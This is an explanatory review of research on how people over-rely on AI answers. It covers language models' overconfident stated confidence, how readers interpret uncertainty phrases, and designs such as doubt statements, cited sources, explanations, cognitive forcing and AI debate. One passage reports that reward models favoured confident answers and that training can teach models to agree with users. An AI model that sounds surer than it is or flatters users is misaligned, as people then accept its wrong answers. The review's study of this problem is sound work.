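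The researchers then varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers were sensibly less confident when an explanation included a phrase such as "I am not sure", but they were more confident when it was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC, which measures how well they separated the two, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

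When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate; readers could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one.

### Do models state their confidence accurately?

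A model could also state its confidence as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to do this. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

In one especially clear example, they asked models to guess the age at which someone died, given only the person's sex and an age the person had reached, and to estimate the chance that the guess was close enough. When a guess had to fall within one year, the models gave it a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was about 10%. When it could be off by 20 years, the models gave it an 81% chance, and the true chance was 92%. Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of about 4 points, compared with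 15 for the others. For users, overconfidence on hard questions is worse than underconfidence on easy ones, because the answers to hard questions are the ones they most need to check.

Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were deliberately unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored each answer with the Brier score:

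Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A program that guessed at random among the four options and always said "25%" would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The guessing program is perfectly calibrated, though, so the Brier score clearly rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of accurate confidence than the paper suggests.

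A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy even when its internal states contain a better one. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal states, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. Phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and how often a model repeated the same answer fell in between.

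Michael and colleagues instead found that stated percentages were slightly better than internal probabilities in three models. However, those models wrote out their reasoning first and had often already named an option by the time they chose it. This inflates the internal probability, so Terranova's comparison is probably fairer.

Training may contribute to language models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research in which reward models favoured confident answers whether or not they were right. If so, the same process that can teach a model to agree with its users can also teach it to sound confident.

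### What does "probably" mean?

Words are a vaguer signal than numbers, even when they match the model's confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to assign probabilities to 14 phrases in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". As a group, people ranked the phrases consistently, but individuals can differ widely in the probability they give a phrase. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare.

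Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase could express. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the most certain ones as less confident. These results come from only seven to ten people per language. The researchers also excluded people who gave very unusual ranges for clear phrases, which may have removed some real disagreement.

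Language models can distort words such as "probable" when they pass them on. Belem and colleagues had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The second headline may have kept readers from believing something false, but neither conveyed how sure the scientists were. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such phrases in much the same order as people do but give them higher probabilities.

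### Is over-reliance a form of truth bias?

People might accept an AI's wrong answers for the same reason they believe most strangers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments that seem to support this. People learned to rely less on a bad adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI could mislead them repeatedly and lose little influence. But they also had little evidence that the adviser was bad, so they may have been reasoning sensibly.

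People's statements about their own trust aren't enough to show whether they trust an AI too much or too little. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, 19 said they trusted them by default, and another 149 didn't mention trust. Those 149 could include many people who believed the chatbot without questioning it, because someone in Levine's truth default wouldn't think to mention trust. So the fact that more participants reported distrust than trust doesn't rule out a general truth bias.

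There is more direct evidence that fluent text and the effort of checking affect trust. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in the same answer when its explanation was longer, which truth bias alone wouldn't explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people weigh this effort against the stakes, checking more carefully before sending an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

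Citations can make an answer look reliable to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers more when they had citations, but those who looked at the citations tended to trust the answers less. Sceptical people may be more likely to look, so this doesn't show that looking lowered their trust.

Accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable. On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers's participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on about 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing its answer. A measure that counts only the wrong answers people accept would classify this as over-reliance, even though the participants had no better basis for choosing.

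That bet doesn't explain why they thought the model was more accurate than it was, since someone can follow an adviser who is right half the time and still know that the advice is often wrong. Truth bias could have contributed to the overestimate, as could persuasive text and the selection of hard questions. The truth default can't be responsible, because the researchers asked about accuracy every time.

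Schemmer's participants usually kept their own answers rather than taking the AI's advice, and people using a highly accurate AI lie detector overruled many of its correct judgments. Both findings count against a strong truth bias towards AI, which would also make people quick to take its advice. Truth bias may matter more when people have no answer of their own, as when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

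Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the same wrong answers while varying how long the text is, how hard the answers are to check and what people know about the AI's accuracy. If people still believed short answers that they could check with one click, from an AI they knew was usually wrong, truth bias would be the most likely explanation.

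## What helps people accept right answers and doubt wrong ones?

Many designs lead people to accept fewer wrong answers from an AI, but they often lead people to accept fewer right ones too. Links to accurate sources and statements of uncertainty have worked better in some experiments. Explanations usually make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

A method improves discernment, rather than just adding doubt, if it widens the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are right. She accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so she ends up with 74 correct answers. A warning that lowers her acceptance rate to 70% for all answers would leave her with 62, while one that lowers it to 70%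 only for wrong answers would leave her with 78.

### Admitting doubt

A chatbot that says it is unsure gives its user a reason to check. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight medical questions, and most of them had help from an AI that was wrong about four. They could also follow links or search the web. Some of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and a less personal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for another.

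| Group | Agreed with AI's right answers | Agreed with AI's wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expressed no doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| No AI (answers that happened to match) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

The first-person phrase therefore improved discernment and raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal phrase had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on accuracy. People without the AI still got 74.2% right, since nearly all of them searched the web and the AI was wrong half the time.

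In the two groups that saw these phrases, people also accepted fewer right answers when the AI expressed doubt about them. With "I'm not sure", acceptance was about 4 points lower for right answers and 8 points lower for wrong ones. With "It's not clear", it was 12 and 15 points lower. Doubt is therefore most useful when a model expresses it mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal signals that could have helped them do this, but their wording conveyed little of that information.

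Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", although few writers would intend that to sound much surer than "pretty sure".

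Marking the doubtful words in an answer has worked less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, and could change their answers. One group saw plain advice, and another saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. A third had to work out the recommended answer from the model's argument, and a fourth saw a reminder to verify the information. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For estimates, moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it.

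| Advice | Logic: right advice followed | Logic: wrong advice followed | Estimates: right advice followed | Estimates: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |

On the logic questions, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so it mostly made people more doubtful of advice, whether right or wrong. On the estimates, it had almost no effect.

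*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors. Marking doubtful relations between parts of the answer made people less likely to click links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that save work

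Language models can write a convincing argument for almost anything, so their explanations may not help people spot mistakes, even though a wrong answer should have a weak argument behind it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people judge beer reviews, judge book reviews and answer law-school test questions, with about 100 people in each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw how confident the AI was, and some also saw reasons for its answer.

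On the beer reviews, people who saw only the confidence figure were 89% accurate, better than the AI (84%) or people working alone (82%). People who also saw reasons were 88% accurate. For beer reviews and test questions, the reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI made such obvious mistakes there that participants learned to ignore it.

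More elaborate displays can also lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases. Acceptance of its right advice rose from 67.8% with the plainest display to 77.4% with the richest, and acceptance of its wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. The share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from about 62% to 67%, but only because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right half the time, the same acceptance rates would give about 56% with either display.

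In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together. They asked 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw an AI's answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to real web pages.

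| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

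People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the AI's explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. In one contradictory explanation, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. This finding rests on only three contradictory explanations, but it suggests that software could help by pointing out contradictions.

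In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this on 340 participants, using mazes for which an AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

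The drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In large ones, where finding the exit without help was hard, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. When the AI listed its moves in words ("left, up, right, up"), people solving medium mazes accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did without an explanation, because they still had to match each word to a place in the maze.

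This account explains much of the difference between the experiments. The line through the maze lets people check the whole answer at a glance, while a paragraph about South America usually adds more claims to check. Few everyday questions have anything like the maze's walls, which make a wrong path easy to see, so chatbots' explanations will seldom be as easy to test.

### Sources that people can check

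In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, widening the gap between the two by 16 points. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they were correct more often, both when the AI was wrong (37% compared with 24%) and when it was right (82% compared with 75%), though these people may simply have been more careful. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening an accurate and relevant page.

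Shorter evidence may work better because it is quicker to read. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read a language model's explanation of why the detail was right. People who saw the paragraphs were faster than those with the whole article and about as accurate. People who read the explanations were also faster, but they missed more errors. For complicated details, the whole article may still be safer.

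The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers told the model to justify each detail, though it sometimes objected to wrong details anyway. A model that looked for errors might have helped more. Still, a retrieved paragraph has an advantage whatever the model's instructions, because its author wrote it before the AI answered and had no reason to defend that answer.

Highlighting can direct attention to the relevant facts, but it can also make an answer look well supported. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted facts in the question and the matching parts of its answer. People then checked answers in nearly 25% less time and were better at recognising right ones. The paper relates its results to research in which misleading citations led people to trust wrong answers, so faster checking isn't evidence that people catch more errors.

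Doctors also have to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI that cited medical sources. They also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

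| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong at first, then took the AI's right answer | Right at first, then gave way when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No citation supported the AI | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |
| At least one supported the AI | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |

Physicians were more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, when its citations seemed to support it. Relying on the citations was reasonable, since the AI was right 93% of the time when most physicians who rated a question saw support in them, compared with 66% otherwise. But these figures don't establish that citations changed anyone's mind, because physicians already convinced by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Every participant saw citations, so the experiment also couldn't measure how much of the overall gain came from them.

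Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Sources therefore help most when they are relevant and people read them. If a chatbot attaches an irrelevant link to a wrong answer, a user who doesn't open it may be worse off than if she had seen no link.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

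Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the example of asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. People who already have their own answer can notice when the AI's is different. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forcing designs, including one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and found no significant differences among them.

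In one study, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion accepted | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

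Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. People became somewhat more discerning, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss in accuracy on its right suggestions cancelled most of the larger gain on its wrong ones. Forcing would be more worthwhile with a less accurate AI, or when missing a mistake does far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

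Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased how often these people picked both the best ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. However, both groups improved substantially at picking the right ingredient to remove.

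Making people work out the AI's answer themselves has had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, leaving the answer unstated reduced acceptance of wrong advice on logic questions by 19 points and of right advice by 8. On estimation questions, people had to finish the AI's calculation. They then followed right and wrong advice equally often, perhaps because many decided the calculation wasn't worth doing.

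A more specific question might prompt better thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trial in which 214 people used AI for writing tasks and reviewed its plan for each piece. Asking them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental effort. But participants found it more helpful to consider "what if" questions, so a company that chose the design its users preferred would have picked one that was less effective at reducing over-reliance.

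### Asking for a second opinion

People who can't judge an argument on its own may do better when they also hear the reply. In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each took three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the conversations, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

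The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the other group about 80. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only nine points higher. Chance could easily produce that difference in samples of this size. The debate was also designed to have one correct side. In ordinary use, a chatbot asked to argue both sides may argue equally well for a true claim and a false one, and a user who started with the right answer could end up abandoning it.

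Debate also doesn't help everyone equally. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), it raised accuracy in judging COVID-19 claims by 15.2% among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who arguably needed the help more.

Showing people reasons for two possible answers can make them hesitate without helping them tell which is right. Bansal and colleagues showed people reasons for the AI's top answer when its confidence was high and for its top two answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve. They still had to solve the problem themselves after doubting the AI.

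*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people went along with a panel of AIs most readily when its members agreed. A single dissenting AI weakened the pressure to conform, and people kept more of their own correct answers. But disagreement also made them less willing to follow the majority, and their decisions didn't necessarily become more accurate.

People can't safely leave the decision to another model either. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

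### Warnings, feedback and training

A reminder to verify the AI's information is easy to add, and in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* it was the most successful of the three designs on the logic questions, where people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. That result is fragile, though, because only 36% of first answers were right, so the rate of giving in to wrong advice is based on roughly 36 cases in each group. Overall accuracy also didn't differ significantly between groups. On the estimation questions, the same reminder lowered acceptance of right advice by 6 points and of wrong advice by 8. General warnings about misinformation have likewise made people doubt true and false information alike.

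The paper also warns that people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer. Its participants typically spent less than ten minutes on the study, too little time for this to happen. A chatbot's regular users see the same disclaimer for months, so even a real improvement in the laboratory might soon disappear.

People learn from feedback how good an AI is, but not necessarily which of its answers to doubt. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, one participant judging book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after it made two mistakes. Another, judging beer reviews, got several wrong on their own and then followed the AI every time. Both responded sensibly to what they had seen, but neither had learned to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. To learn that, they would need feedback that shows what the AI's mistakes have in common, for example that the AI is often wrong about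 recent events.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't always make them doubt wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, even when the researchers had made sure the AI was wrong. Paying them for accuracy didn't undo this, and AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites other research in which making checking more worthwhile reduced over-reliance. Money may help only when people have a practical way to check, because without other evidence they can't become more accurate by caring more.

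Training could help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals to teach "AI literacy" and to run "reliance drills" that monitor whether employees rely too much on AI. A good drill would mix right answers with wrong ones. If every answer were wrong, employees could pass by rejecting everything, a habit that would lead them to reject right answers at work.

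### Declining to answer

A model can also leave users with fewer errors to spot by withholding answers that are probably wrong. Suppose a chatbot would get 80 of 100 questions right, but it declines 20 of the 100, including 12 it would have got wrong. It then gives 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A user who accepts every answer now accepts 8 wrong ones instead of 20, though she has to find the other 20 answers elsewhere.

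Having an AI decline to give some advice helps only if people still listen to the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the AI declined to advise on some randomly chosen decisions. People in that group who considered themselves financial experts then accepted 53.3% of its later advice, compared with 38.2% among self-described experts whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% when the AI sometimes declined and 73.4% when it always advised, a difference that was not statistically significant.

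The self-described experts who always received advice also became less willing to accept it when their first choice was wrong. They accepted 56.7% of suggestions early on and 41.4% later. With the selective AI, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. But they estimate that this effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

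This experiment shows that selective advice can reduce under-reliance among confident people. Because all the advice was sound, the experiment doesn't show whether they would also resist a wrong answer. They might even trust the AI too much, assuming that it gives advice only when it is right.

Questioning a user's premise works in a similar way, because she no longer has to notice the false assumption herself. As with any correction, she may not accept it, and a model that also questions sound premises will teach her to ignore its objections. *Is That Clear?* cites an encouraging result on a related method, in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. Instead of flatly contradicting a user who says that the museum's director resigned, a model could ask how she knows. A question might annoy her less when she is right,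 but it would also be easier to ignore when she is wrong.

### Use outside the laboratory

Wrong answers are much rarer in real use than in most of these experiments, so it is harder to stay alert for them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined an AI built into the medical records of 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of them, about 8%. The final records included 67 of these recommendations. In 118 cases, the AI also helped clinicians remove every risk they had introduced in their own first notes.

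The clinicians let through more than half of the harmful advice, although nearly all of the AI's guidance on treatment matched local guidelines. The study didn't compare ways of presenting the advice, and it measured what clinicians wrote rather than what happened to patients. It does show that a practical method must be selective. If an alert made clinicians reconsider every recommendation, about 12 in 13 alerts would concern a record without harmful advice, and busy staff would have good reason to start clicking past them.

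People's desire for convenience also works against these methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often delegate work to AI to save effort, so making them do the work themselves removes part of the benefit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources without an explanation added about half a minute to each question when the AI was wrong, and 11 seconds when it was right. Many people would mind that delay for a trivia question, though few would for a medical decision. Having the AI express doubt takes no extra time, but people who read "I'm not sure" were less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to make their chatbots sound certain.

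### What designers and users can do

A designer should measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, then weight them by how often the AI is right. In Kim and colleagues' results, sources alone gave the widest gap between the two, but sources with an explanation would produce more correct final answers for any AI that is right more than about 57% of the time. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A trivia site could reasonably include the explanation, while a site that advises on drug doses might leave it out.

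The display with the best evidence behind it puts a short passage from a real source next to the claim it supports, with a link to the full source. Software should first check that the passage supports the claim, because people find even random citations reassuring. The AI should express doubt in plain words, and only where its internal signals or past errors suggest that it may be wrong. Designers can reserve interruptions, such as asking users for their own answer first, for decisions where a mistake would be serious. They should also test a design for weeks, with the AI making errors at a realistic rate, and not choose it by user ratings alone.

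A user can't check everything, so it makes sense to focus on answers where a mistake would have serious consequences. If she already has an opinion, she can write it down before asking, which makes a disagreement harder to overlook. She can then open the source for the one or two claims her decision depends on and look for the sentence that supports each one. She can also check whether the numbers in the answer are consistent with each other. If there is no source, she can ask for the best case against the answer, but she should treat that as a list of things to look up, since the model can produce an equally fluent argument for the wrong side.
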